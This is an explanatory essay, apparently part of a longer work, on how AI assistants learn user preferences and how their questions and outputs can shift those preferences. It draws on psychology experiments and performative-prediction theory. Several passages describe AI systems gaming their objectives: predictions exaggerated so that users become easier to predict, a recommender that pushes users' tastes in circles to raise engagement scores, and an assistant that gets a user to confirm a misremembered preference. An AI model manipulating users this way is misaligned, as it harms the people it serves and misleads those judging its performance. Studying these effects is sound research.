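One reply is that a preference can be real without being perfectly consistent. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which Bradley-Terry can express as a score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where people's choices vary because they weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But they object that the same 75% can come from something the system shouldn't learn.

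Three readers of the digest show why. Each has picked the long version on 75 of 100 occasions.

- The first leans towards long items whatever the wording or layout, and picks them about 75% of the time in every condition.
- The second always picks the long version when the button reads "in depth", and picks it half the time when the button reads "long". Each label appeared on 50 occasions.
- The third always taps the left-hand button, and the long version happened to be on the left 75 times.

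Bradley-Terry gives all three readers the same gap. That gap is right for the first reader, but for the third it reflects only the layout, and putting the long version on the left exactly half the time would bring the figure down to 50%. The second reader is harder to interpret. If the digest will always carry the label "in depth", a designer could reasonably say that this reader prefers long items under that label. If the assistant will choose the length silently, there is no label, and neither 100% nor 50% is clearly right.

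The reply is therefore good if the system asked in contexts like those in which it will act, and if the designer randomised whatever shouldn't matter. It doesn't work for a dataset if nobody recorded the wording or the order.

### Do preferences settle with experience?

A second reply is that first answers are unreliable, but people find out what they like by trying things. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that with practice, feedback and real consequences, people's choices come to reflect preferences they already had. On this view, most of the classic experiments tested people when they knew least about what they liked, and hypothetical questions to a new annotator do the same. A user who has read 200 digests knows much better than a new user which length suits them.

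Experience surely helps when the user can notice a mistake. Someone who asks for long items and never finishes them will probably stop asking. But the experiment with the unpleasant tone suggests a limit. People heard the tone, named a price and experienced the result nine times, and the number in the opening question still influenced what they asked for. They couldn't tell from the experience that 60 cents was too much or 40 too little, although they could feel the difference between 10 seconds of the tone and 60 seconds.

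That result also complicates the marks of a genuine preference that Ghafouri and colleagues list: stability over time, resistance to framing, success in predicting behaviour and a sensible relation to the person's other attitudes. Answers that grew out of an arbitrary anchor can be stable over time and largely consistent with the person's other attitudes. To find out whether a stable answer began with the system's own question, a designer has to randomly assign users different opening questions and see whether their later answers still differ.

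The two positions are closer than they look, because both accept that some answers reflect settled preferences and others don't. They differ on the proportion, which probably depends on the subject. For example, users get quick and repeated evidence about whether a digest is the right length, but almost none about how an AI model should answer a question on abortion.

### Answers meant to steer the system

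A user who knows that a system learns from feedback can choose an answer for its effect on the system instead of answering sincerely. The A in the equation for the report represents this strategic choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, in which people changed their responses when they believed that these would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. This isn't quite lying, because a person who would tolerate an unfair offer but doesn't want machines to make such offers is answering a different question, about how the system should behave. That may be the better question for a model that serves millions of people, but the answer is misleading if a personal assistant is meant to learn what this one user would accept.

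Behaviour can serve the same purpose as ratings. A listener who enjoys a sentimental song might skip it so that the music service won't play similar songs all week.

Exaggeration can be rational. Suppose the digest has room for two stories, and the reader rates topics out of 10. The assistant replaces any topic rated below 7 with something the reader doesn't care about. It leads with the highest-rated topic, and the lead story counts double because it is twice as long. The reader's true ratings are 8 for local news and 6 for rugby.

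| Ratings the reader gives | What the assistant sends | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Local news 8, rugby 6 (honest) | Local news in the lead, then filler | 2 × 8 + 0 = 16 |
| Local news 8, rugby 9 | Rugby in the lead, then local news | 2 × 6 + 8 = 20 |
| Local news 10, rugby 9 | Local news in the lead, then rugby | 2 × 8 + 6 = 22 |

The reader gets the worst digest by answering honestly. Exaggerating their interest in rugby improves it, but the assistant then ranks rugby as their favourite topic and puts the wrong story first. The reader can correct that only by exaggerating their interest in local news as well. The digest is then exactly right, but the assistant's estimates of the reader's interest in both topics are too high. If the same assistant can also buy things, it might suggest a season ticket to someone who was only trying to keep a short match report.

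None of the methods for tracking drift would help, since the reader will go on giving rugby a 9 every week. The assistant's best remedy is to remove the reason for exaggerating, for example by dropping the cut-off or by letting the reader keep a topic with a switch separate from its rating. The roulette wheel in the betting experiment likewise ensured that no student could gain by naming a false price, yet most of them still priced the long shot above a bet they would rather have played.

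## How being asked changes later preferences

Suppose the weekly question about length makes a reader start noticing length. Stories whose length never used to bother the reader begin to feel padded, and after two months the reader really does want shorter ones. A better-worded question wouldn't help, because the answer is accurate. By contrast, a reader who exaggerates an interest in rugby to save a short match report likes rugby as much as before.

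Measurement reactivity occurs when being asked changes a person's later preferences or behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any effect of measurement on what people think, feel or do. In the equation for the reader's next latent preference, measurement reactivity is the contribution of the question, Q.

An assistant can't detect reactivity from its own logs, because a user whose taste was changed by the questions gives the new answer under any wording and in any context, just as they would if their taste had drifted for ordinary reasons. Showing that the questions caused the change requires comparing people who were asked with similar people who weren't. Psychologists and marketing researchers have done this many times, but they have nearly always measured what people did later, not what they preferred. Behavior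 can change when preferences don't. For example, a question about flossing may remind someone to floss without making them like it any more.

### Asking whether people will buy a car

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman found that people overestimate how likely they are to do something socially desirable, but that making the prediction makes them more likely to do it. Researchers now call this second finding the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect.

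Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, tested whether asking people what they intend to buy changes what they actually buy, using a national sample of more than 40,000 people. Asking people once whether they intended to buy a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35% in relative terms. If 20 in every 1,000 people would have bought a car without being asked, about 27 in 1,000 would buy one after being asked.

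Asking repeatedly, however, lowered the purchase rate among people with little intention of buying. Morwitz and her colleagues had predicted this and called it polarisation, meaning that each question pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

If polarisation happens with assistants, a weekly question could turn a mild taste for long items into a strong one, and a mild dislike into a refusal. But the study compared members of a survey panel with people outside it, adjusting for demographic differences, rather than randomly assigning people to be asked. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2007) point out in *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings* that people may have joined or left the panel for reasons that also affect what they buy, and adjusting for age or income would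 not remove that bias.

### Satisfaction surveys

In *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects*, Dholakia and Morwitz (2002) randomly divided customers of a financial services firm into two groups. Interviewers telephoned one group to ask how satisfied they were with a programme they belonged to, and did not call the other. A year later, the surveyed customers were over three times as likely to have opened new accounts and less than half as likely to have left, according to *How customer surveys can affect customer purchase behaviors*, a post by the customer-feedback firm Genroe that quotes the researchers' summary. The effect grew for several months before it began to fade, which is hard to explain if the call was just a reminder.

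Asking about satisfaction is closer to what an assistant does than asking about buying a car, since most star ratings are answers to "How satisfied were you?" But the researchers compared the unasked customers only with those who took part, not with everyone they had called. People who agree to a phone survey about their bank probably like the bank more than people who hang up.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the survey has no effect. Half the customers are loyal and have a 10% chance of opening an account, and the other half have a 2% chance. In the unasked group, 6% will open accounts. If only loyal customers answer the phone, 10% of the surveyed group will open accounts, and the survey will seem to have raised the rate by two thirds.

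But selection alone could triple the rate only if at most a third of the customers called took part, and if exactly a third did, they would have to have opened every new account. Dholakia and Morwitz also checked for earlier differences between the groups, found only that respondents already had more accounts, and adjusted for that. So the survey probably had some effect, but the threefold figure is likely too high.

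Anderson and colleagues show how far off such a comparison can be. They studied a catalogue company that had sent out 29 surveys over four years. Before they corrected for who received a survey and who chose to answer, responding seemed to raise purchase frequency by 15%. After correction, responding lowered it by 17%, with the largest drop among newer customers. The correction depends on a statistical model, so the negative figure isn't certain either. But managers would have concluded from the raw data that surveys were good for business, when the surveys may have been driving new customers away.

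*Understanding the effects of post service experience surveys* studied customers of an American oil-change chain. The data covered more than 11,000 customers and 75,000 visits over seven years, according to strategy+business, and about 8,000 of the customers filled in questionnaires. The survey made those customers feel better about their visit, but they took longer to come back the next time. The paper adds that their visits after that came sooner, and it warns firms that survey satisfaction continuously against asking too often.

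A recommender that treated return visits as implicit feedback would have counted the delay as a sign that customers liked the service less, when they had just become happier with it. The researchers suggest that customers draw inferences from being surveyed, as well as retrieving an opinion. If so, a user asked "Are these items too long?" might infer that other readers have complained, or that the assistant is about to change something.

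### How large the effect is

Three reviews have pooled the experiments. They report effects either as d, the difference between the averages of the asked and unasked groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), or in a form that can be converted to d.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect size of 0.24. In one of the studies, 26% of students who had been asked about their intentions reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of the rest. Small studies with large effects were suspiciously common, which suggests publication bias, because small studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. When the researchers included estimates of the missing results, the average fell to 0.15.

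*A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) pooled 104 studies, some of them unpublished, and found an average correlation of 0.137, equivalent to a d of about 0.28.

Miles and colleagues could include later trials, several of them large and preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before they saw any results. Across 43 trials of health-related behaviour, the average effect was 0.06. It was −0.02 in the six preregistered trials, which included 59,053 people in total, and 0.09 in the other 37.

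These numbers are easier to compare as percentages. Suppose half of the people would have done something without being asked:

| Evidence | d | Share who do it after being asked |
|---|---|---|
| 104 published and unpublished studies | 0.28 | 62% |
| 116 published tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same tests, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 57% |
| 37 health trials without preregistration | 0.09 | 54% |
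| All 43 health trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| 6 preregistered health trials | −0.02 | 49% |

In the largest preregistered trial, researchers sent letters about bowel cancer screening to 39,538 people in the UK and enclosed a questionnaire with half of the letters. The questionnaire didn't increase the number who went for screening.

The gap between the reviews is partly due to how they found their studies. Wood and colleagues included only published work that used the vocabulary of the question-behaviour effect, and researchers who use the term are usually hoping to find the effect. Miles and colleagues looked for any randomised trial in which some people answered questions and others didn't.

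The effect may still exist. Results varied across the preregistered trials more than chance would explain, so some questions may have raised the behaviour and others lowered it. Miles and colleagues also scored every trial for risk of bias, and the half with the lower risk still showed a small effect of 0.07. In the postal trials, many people counted as asked may have thrown the questionnaire away, which would dilute any effect on those who read it. However, Wood and colleagues found no sign that field studies with higher response rates had larger effects.

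A single question in an app probably has an effect close to zero, with occasional exceptions. Wood and colleagues found that the effect was more than twice as large in laboratories (0.38) as in the field (0.17), and shrank as the time between the question and the behaviour increased. They also excluded satisfaction surveys, so their average is weak evidence about ratings.

The wording of the question seems to matter. Two of the reviews, by Wood and colleagues and by Spangenberg and colleagues, found that asking people to predict what they will do ("Will you read the long version this week?") had a larger effect than asking what they intend to do. In Wood and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.29 for prediction questions and 0.12 for intention questions.

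### Why a question would change anyone

The explanation matters because some candidates involve a change in the latent preference and others don't. Spangenberg and colleagues sort the theories into four families. They worked out what each family predicts about when the effect should be larger or smaller, then counted how many of the predictions held:

| Family | What the question is supposed to do | Predictions that held |
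|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | It brings an existing opinion to mind, and the opinion then guides the next decision | 2 of 8 |
| Consistency | It makes people notice a gap between what they should do and what they have done, and they act to close it | 7 of 12 |
| Fluency | It makes the same decision easier to think through next time, and people mistake the ease for an inclination | 2 of 7 |
| Motivation | It sets up an intention that stays active until they carry it out | 5 of 10 |

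If the attitude theory is right, asking causes few problems for an assistant. A reader who says "longer" already leaned that way and now acts on that preference more reliably, so their behaviour becomes a better guide to their taste. If the fluency theory is right, the effect is worse, because the reader drifts towards whatever the question happened to mention. If the consistency theory is right, the reader chooses the 300-word analysis because they think a well-informed person ought to, and they may or may not come to enjoy it.

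The count favours consistency, but it's a rough method. When a theory predicts that a factor makes no difference, any non-significant result counts as a success. For example, the motivation family's prediction that the effect doesn't fade with time counted as a success. In Spangenberg and colleagues' data, the average correlation fell from 0.191 with no delay to 0.119 after more than six months, but the differences weren't statistically significant overall. Wood and colleagues, however, found a significant decline.

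Wood and colleagues tested several of the same ideas by rating each study on how strongly a given mechanism should have operated. Attitude accessibility was related to the size of the effect but explained almost none of the variation. The best-known consistency theory is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs, and their measure of it was unrelated to the size of the effect. Effects were smaller for behaviours that should have been easier to imagine, whereas the theory that imagining a behaviour produces the effect predicts larger ones.

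Another problem for dissonance theory is that the largest attempt to reproduce one of its classic results, across many laboratories, failed. In the classic design, people write an essay against their own opinion and then shift towards what they wrote. *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses possible reasons for the failure, including that the procedure may not have made people feel they had a choice. Researchers have compared the question-behaviour effect to this design, so the failure weakens the consistency account but does not settle whether it is correct.

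Several mechanisms may operate at once, or different questions may trigger different ones. Nobody can yet predict which way a given question from an assistant will shift the user's preferences.

### A system that keeps asking

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people only once, whereas an assistant may ask every week for years. The closest human evidence comes from panels, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier rounds on the people who answer later ones.

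*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* distinguishes two forms of this effect. Either people's behaviour, thoughts or feelings change, perhaps because they start monitoring themselves, or only their reports change. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* lists ways the reports alone could change: people may shift their internal standards, reinterpret what counts, or get tired of answering.

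Unemployment statistics illustrate the difficulty. In the monthly American labour force survey, people in their first interview have long reported more unemployment than people interviewed several times. The earlier interviews might have prompted some people to find work. But repeat respondents may also have learned which answers lead to more questions, and people without jobs may be more likely to drop out. If long-standing users of a digest complain less than new ones, the same three explanations are possible.

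Studies that prompt people several times a day are closer to how often an assistant might ask. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people's emotional clarity (how well they understood their own feelings) rose during the study, regardless of how often they were asked each day. If the questions caused the rise, we would expect more questions to cause a larger one. Either a few questions were enough, or something else about taking part was responsible.

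Other evidence on repetition is limited and mixed. Morwitz and her colleagues found that repeated questions lowered purchases among people with low intent. *Double Dosing* (McFadden and Finney, 2023) reports a randomised trial in a testing setting, in which asking once worked as well as asking twice. Wood and colleagues found no relation between the number of questions and the size of the effect, but most of their studies asked just one question about intentions, so they were unlikely to detect one.

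Another potentially important difference between an ordinary panel and an assistant is that a survey agency doesn't act on anyone's answers. A person who tells it every month that they want more local news keeps getting the same newspaper. An assistant's user has a reason to think harder about their answer, because it changes what they see next.

### Choosing something and then liking it more

Making pairwise choices may also change what people like. In Jack Brehm's classic experiment, published in 1956, women rated household appliances, chose one of two they had rated similarly to take home, and then rated everything again. Their rating of the chosen appliance rose and their rating of the rejected one fell. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading", and for fifty years they treated it as proof that choices change preferences.

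Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the design produces spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a reader's true liking is 7 out of 10 for science stories and 5 for politics. Each time the reader gives a rating, it comes out one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. There are four equally likely sets of first ratings:

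| Science | Politics | Does the researcher use this pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | No |
| 8 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 6 | Yes, because they look equally liked |
| 6 | 4 | No |

The researcher now asks the reader to choose between the two topics they rated equally. The reader picks science, having preferred it all along. In the second round, the ratings average 7 for science and 5 for politics, because each rating is as likely to be too high as too low. The chosen topic has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, so the researcher reports two points of spreading even though the reader's preferences haven't changed.

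The choice provided information about people's preferences that was missing from the first ratings. By separating the chosen topics from the rejected ones, the researcher also separated them by how much people actually liked them, so the second ratings were bound to reflect that difference.

Chen and Risen correct for this with a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings that came before it, so any spreading in this group must be the artefact. In the example, it would again be two points. If people who chose after the first rating but before the second showed 2.5 points of spreading, the choice itself would account for the remaining half a point. When Chen and Risen ran the control, they found spreading among people who hadn't chosen yet.

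Another solution is to use a choice that can't reveal existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose between holiday destinations they couldn't actually see. Afterwards, people's ratings rose for the destinations they believed they had picked, but not when a computer had made the choice for them.

Part of the classic finding holds up in studies designed to avoid the artefact. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 such studies, with about 2,200 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.40. That is considerably larger than the question-behaviour effect, although these were mostly laboratory studies that measured ratings soon after the choice.

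This is the section's most direct evidence for an assistant that learns from pairwise comparisons, because the experiments use the comparisons that teach it the most, those between options the user likes about equally. Suppose that each time a reader picks a version, the Bradley-Terry gap moves 0.1 towards it (an invented figure). A reader who starts out indifferent and happens to pick "long" five times in a row will then have a 62% chance of picking it again. For a reader who happens to pick "short" five times instead, the chance of picking "long" will be 38%. Both readers now have a real but modest preference, and the assistant will estimate it correctly, but its questions and chance created the difference between them.

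### Defending a choice one never made

If people come to like what they believe they chose, they might also come to like something they mistakenly believe they chose. Choice blindness studies test this by secretly swapping people's choices.

In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people saw pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained, often in detail, why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

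Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to the task of comparing AI responses for RLHF. Fifty participants recruited online each read 20 conversations and picked the better of two responses for each. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. The page showed only that response, without an A or B label.

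Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, they saw a response that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

That case is less typical than the 91% suggests. Wu sorted the written justifications by which response they matched:

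| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly adopt the false choice. Over a third of the comments still matched the participant's original pick, so those participants may have written from memory without looking closely at the page. Some participants probably noticed the swap and kept quiet, as paid workers might when they suspect a glitch. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did the initial sorting, which is another reason to treat the exact shares with caution.

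The study is good evidence that people monitor their own recorded choices poorly, but weak evidence that existing preference data are wrong. Ordinary feedback pages don't swap anyone's answers, and they usually don't ask for a written justification. They also often keep both responses on the screen, as Wu acknowledges. Wu argues that someone who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same bad label in the data as someone who never notices. But participants in the experiment had already clicked on the response they preferred, and a normal system would have stored that click correctly. The swap would corrupt the data only if the system learned from the justification or asked the user to confirm the wrong choice.

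Wu also didn't measure whether participants' preferences changed, but earlier experiments did. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues had people choose again between the same pairs of faces. Those who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected.

The effect also extends from faces to political opinions. In a study published in 2013, Lars Hall and colleagues surveyed voters during a Swedish general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly altered the answers to put each voter in the opposite camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. After they had discussed the answers and seen their total score, as many as 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, although that figure includes people who were undecided from the start.

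In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the change lasts. They altered participants' answers to political questions, then had some participants only confirm the altered answers and others also give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they accepted an altered answer, their attitudes were still closer to it a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for it.

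### When an assistant misremembers

No published experiment has tested choice blindness with an assistant's memory, so what follows is inference. An assistant with an inaccurate note about a user's preferences can tell the user something false about them without any sleight of hand.

Suppose the reader once said "Shorter on weekdays, please", and a language model merged this with an older note into "Prefers short items". On Saturday the assistant writes: "Since you prefer short items, I've cut the long read. Is that because you're busy?" The reader vaguely remembers asking for something shorter and says yes, it has been a hectic month. The reader has now accepted a preference they never stated and given a reason for it. Strandberg's experiments found the larger shift in this condition. The assistant saves the reply as confirmation of the note, which was wrong when it was written but will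 become true if the reader comes to prefer short items at weekends too.

The effect is probably smaller with an assistant than in the laboratory. The experimenters showed people what looked like a direct record of their own choice, moments after they had made it. An assistant's paraphrase is easier to dispute, and the user can often scroll back to the original message. A reader who misses long articles will also notice their absence, whatever the assistant has noted, so the risk is probably greater for preferences that users rarely examine, such as how cautious they want financial advice to be.

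However, a small distortion may be harder to catch than a complete reversal. Dropping "on weekdays" leaves a sentence that still sounds like something the reader would say.

A sensible precaution is to store the user's exact words with the date, and to quote them instead of a summary when the assistant refers to an old preference. For an important preference, it's better to ask again without mentioning the old answer. The people in Kirk and colleagues' study who endorsed their own two-year-old instructions were reading what they had actually written. Choice blindness suggests some of them would also have endorsed an altered version, so a user's "yes, that's still right" is weak evidence that a note is accurate.

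### A randomised test for reactivity

A company could test whether its questions change users' preferences by randomly assigning each user to be asked or not, and separately to receive personalised or fixed outputs. At the end, it would measure every user's preferences once, in the same way.

Crossing the two is necessary because asking normally changes the outputs as well. If readers who get the weekly question come to like longer items, the question may have changed their taste, or they may have grown used to the longer items the assistant sent in response to their answers. With fixed outputs, everyone gets the same digest, so any difference between asked and unasked readers must come from the question. In the personalised groups, the assistant should adapt only to reading behaviour and ignore the weekly answers. Otherwise, from the first week, asked readers would differ from unasked readers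 both in being asked and in having their answers shape the digest.

Suppose 20,000 new readers take part, 5,000 in each group. After eight weeks, each chooses between a long and a short version of the next day's issue. All of these numbers are invented:

| Share choosing the long version | Fixed outputs | Personalised outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 50% | 54% |
| Asked every week | 53% | 61% |

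With fixed outputs, being asked raised the share by 3 points, which is the effect of measurement reactivity alone. Personalised outputs raised it by 4 points among readers who were never asked. If the two effects simply added, the share would be 57% among readers who were asked and got personalised outputs. It was 61%, 4 points higher, so each effect strengthens the other. For example, the question may have led readers to finish more long items, and the assistant may have responded by sending more of them.

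The standard error is 1 point for a difference between two groups of this size and 1.4 for the extra 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. With 1,000 readers in each group, the standard errors would be 2.2 and 3.2, and the same results would be weak evidence of an effect. The best estimates of the question-behaviour effect are around 3 points or less, so a small trial that found no effect would not rule one out.

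Several details can spoil the test:

- The company has to count everyone it assigned to be asked, including those who ignored the question. Comparing only the people who answered would repeat the mistake in the satisfaction surveys. If 30% of readers answer, and the question affects nobody else, then a 3-point effect in the whole group means 10 points among those who answered.
- The final measure should be new to everybody. If it repeats the weekly question, the asked readers will have had eight weeks of practice, and their reports may differ even if their tastes don't.
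- Polarisation could hide in the average. If questions push half the readers towards long items and the other half towards short ones, the share will stay at 50%. The company can check by splitting readers according to what they read in the first few days, before the questions began.
- There should be no opening questionnaire, because that would mean asking everyone. To see whether an effect lasts, the company could measure a random half of each group at eight weeks and the other half at six months.

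Medical researchers have a related method, the Solomon four-group design, in which only half of the participants answer questions before a treatment. *Effect of a tailored leaflet to promote diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that researchers planned to use this design, with 50 people in each of the four groups, to test whether the questions themselves affected the results. They switched to an ordinary two-group trial when they recruited too few people.

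A company whose assistant has millions of users could easily recruit participants, and software companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. Even so, there is no public record of any company running this test on an AI product.

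## How outputs can move preferences toward the system's guess

An assistant can change a reader's taste without asking any questions, because the reader may get used to what it sends. Suppose the reader's ideal item is 100 words long, but the assistant guesses 200. After some 200-word items, the reader's ideal rises to 110, and the reader reports 110. The assistant lowers its guess, but not all the way to 110, and the reader starts getting used to the new length. The reader answers honestly each time, but each report makes the original guess look a little less wrong than it was. This is an induced preference change, which is a change in the latent preference caused by the system's own questions or outputs. In the equation for the next latent preference, it comes from O.

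### A two-line model

A very simple model shows how far such a loop can go. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the reader's taste and g the assistant's guess, which is also what it sends. Each round, the taste moves a fraction a of the way towards what the assistant sent, and the guess moves a fraction b of the way towards the reader's report:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a × (gₜ − xₜ)

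gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + b × (xₜ − gₜ)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap between guess and taste:

gₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a − b) × (gₜ − xₜ)

Let 0 stand for 100 words and 1 for 200, so the reader starts at 0 and the guess at 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the gap shrinks by 40% a round:

| Round | Reader's taste | Assistant's guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
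| 2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

We can find where they meet by adding up the reader's steps. Each step is a times the current gap, and the gaps 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The reader therefore moves 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 of the way to the first guess, to an ideal of 125 words. In general, the gaps add up to 1/(a + b), so the reader moves a/(a + b) of the way.

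Only the ratio of a to b affects where they settle. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, the reader still ends up at 125 words, but takes roughly ten times as long. If the assistant ignores feedback (b = 0), the reader eventually reaches 200, the extreme case of lock-in. With a at 0.1, raising b to 0.6 cuts the shift to 0.1/0.7 = 0.14 of the initial gap, or 114 words, so responding to feedback faster reduces how far a wrong guess moves the reader.

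The choice of discount affects how far the reader moves towards the assistant's first guess. Exponential discounting is the second line of the model with b = 1 − γ. If a is 0.01, the reader moves 9% of the way with a discount of 0.9 and 33% with a discount of 0.98. The slower setting was much better at ignoring noise, but it also gives the reader more time to move towards a mistaken guess.

Faster learning helps only if asking has no effect on the answers or on the reader's taste. Suppose the assistant displays its guess beside the question and this pulls the report 30% of the way towards the guess, as in the earlier example of film ratings. A b of 0.3 then has the same effect as a b of 0.21, and the shift grows from 0.25 to 0.32. If the assistant asks more often to learn faster, the extra questions may also change the reader's taste, for better or worse.

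### Accurate predictions of a changed reader

By round 10 the assistant's guess is within one word of the reader's ideal. Its error would have fallen in the same way if the reader's taste had never moved and b had been 0.4. So we can't tell from the assistant's accuracy whether it has changed the reader's taste.

The company knows its own b, and in a model this simple it could work out a from the speed of convergence. It could also see the reports rise from 100 to 125 words. But real reports are noisy, and ordinary drift would produce much the same pattern, so the company would again need a comparison group, this time of similar readers who received something else.

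Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory separates two standards for a good prediction:

- A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
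- A prediction is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formula can describe a reader on a train. Suppose that the reader would pick long items 70% of the time if left alone, and that predicting "long" with more confidence makes the reader pick it more often:

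actual rate = 0.7 + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 0.5)

If the assistant predicts that the reader will pick long items 70% of the time, the reader picks them 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the actual rate to 74.8%. The two soon converge at 75%.

| Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (the uninfluenced rate) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
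| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal prediction is nearly 7 points too high, yet it has the lowest error because it makes the reader more one-sided and so easier to predict. The assistant can therefore reduce its error by exaggerating. Whether real systems would learn to exploit this is part of the dispute over which preferences to serve.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much in response to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictions are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general a stable prediction can be far from optimal.

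The coin has a single stable point, so the assistant's starting guess doesn't matter. In the two-line model, every length at which guess and taste match is stable. A first guess of 200 words leads to 125, and a first guess of 300 leads to 150, and both end with no error. Perdomo and colleagues' framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. That seems fine for a coin, but it doesn't account for a reader who is still used to last year's digests.

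### Exposure can also put people off

The first line of the two-line model assumes that people come to like what they see. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, use the same rule, but only as one of three. They took three effects from psychology, wrote an equation for each and simulated what happens when a recommender meets a user who follows it:

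| Effect | How taste changes each round | A reader who dislikes rugby but keeps getting rugby stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | It moves towards whatever the system showed | Comes to like rugby more |
| Operant conditioning | It moves towards an item that was better than expected, and away from one that was worse | Could go either way, depending on what they expected |
| Hedonic adaptation | It moves back towards a fixed baseline, whatever the system showed | Goes on disliking rugby in the long run |

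All three have some experimental support. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of invented products with unfamiliar proportions, and each additional exposure raised their rating of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the unfamiliarity. In another study, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. The two tendencies can also occur in sequence. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes an inverted U in music, in which liking for a song rises over the first few listens and then falls as people tire of it.

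In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating produced very different results under different rules. With mere exposure, the user's taste settled on one item. With operant conditioning, the user's liking for an item climbed until their expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then started a decline, but the system kept recommending the item until the user lost interest altogether and moved on to another. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, so their equation for operant conditioning may be wrong. They didn't test any of the equations on data from a real recommender.

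Outputs can also influence users by putting them off. Suppose long items tire the reader, so that each round their taste moves a tenth of the gap *away* from what the assistant sent. Then a is −0.1, and a/(a + b) is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5. The assistant keeps adjusting toward the reader's taste as that taste moves away, and they meet at 50 words. That is twice as far from the reader's original 100 as they moved under a pull of the same strength.

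Hedonic adaptation offers some protection. If the reader in the original example also moves 1% of the way back to 100 words each round, the shift eventually fades. But it halves only about every 90 rounds, so a daily digest could distort the reader's taste for months.

The study's most worrying simulation involves a recommender with "momentum", which shows only items in the direction its estimate of the user's taste has just moved. When users followed the mere-exposure rule, this recommender beat the standard method on both average ratings and variety because it kept pushing their tastes around in circles. A company that judged its recommender by engagement and diversity would probably adopt it.

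### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

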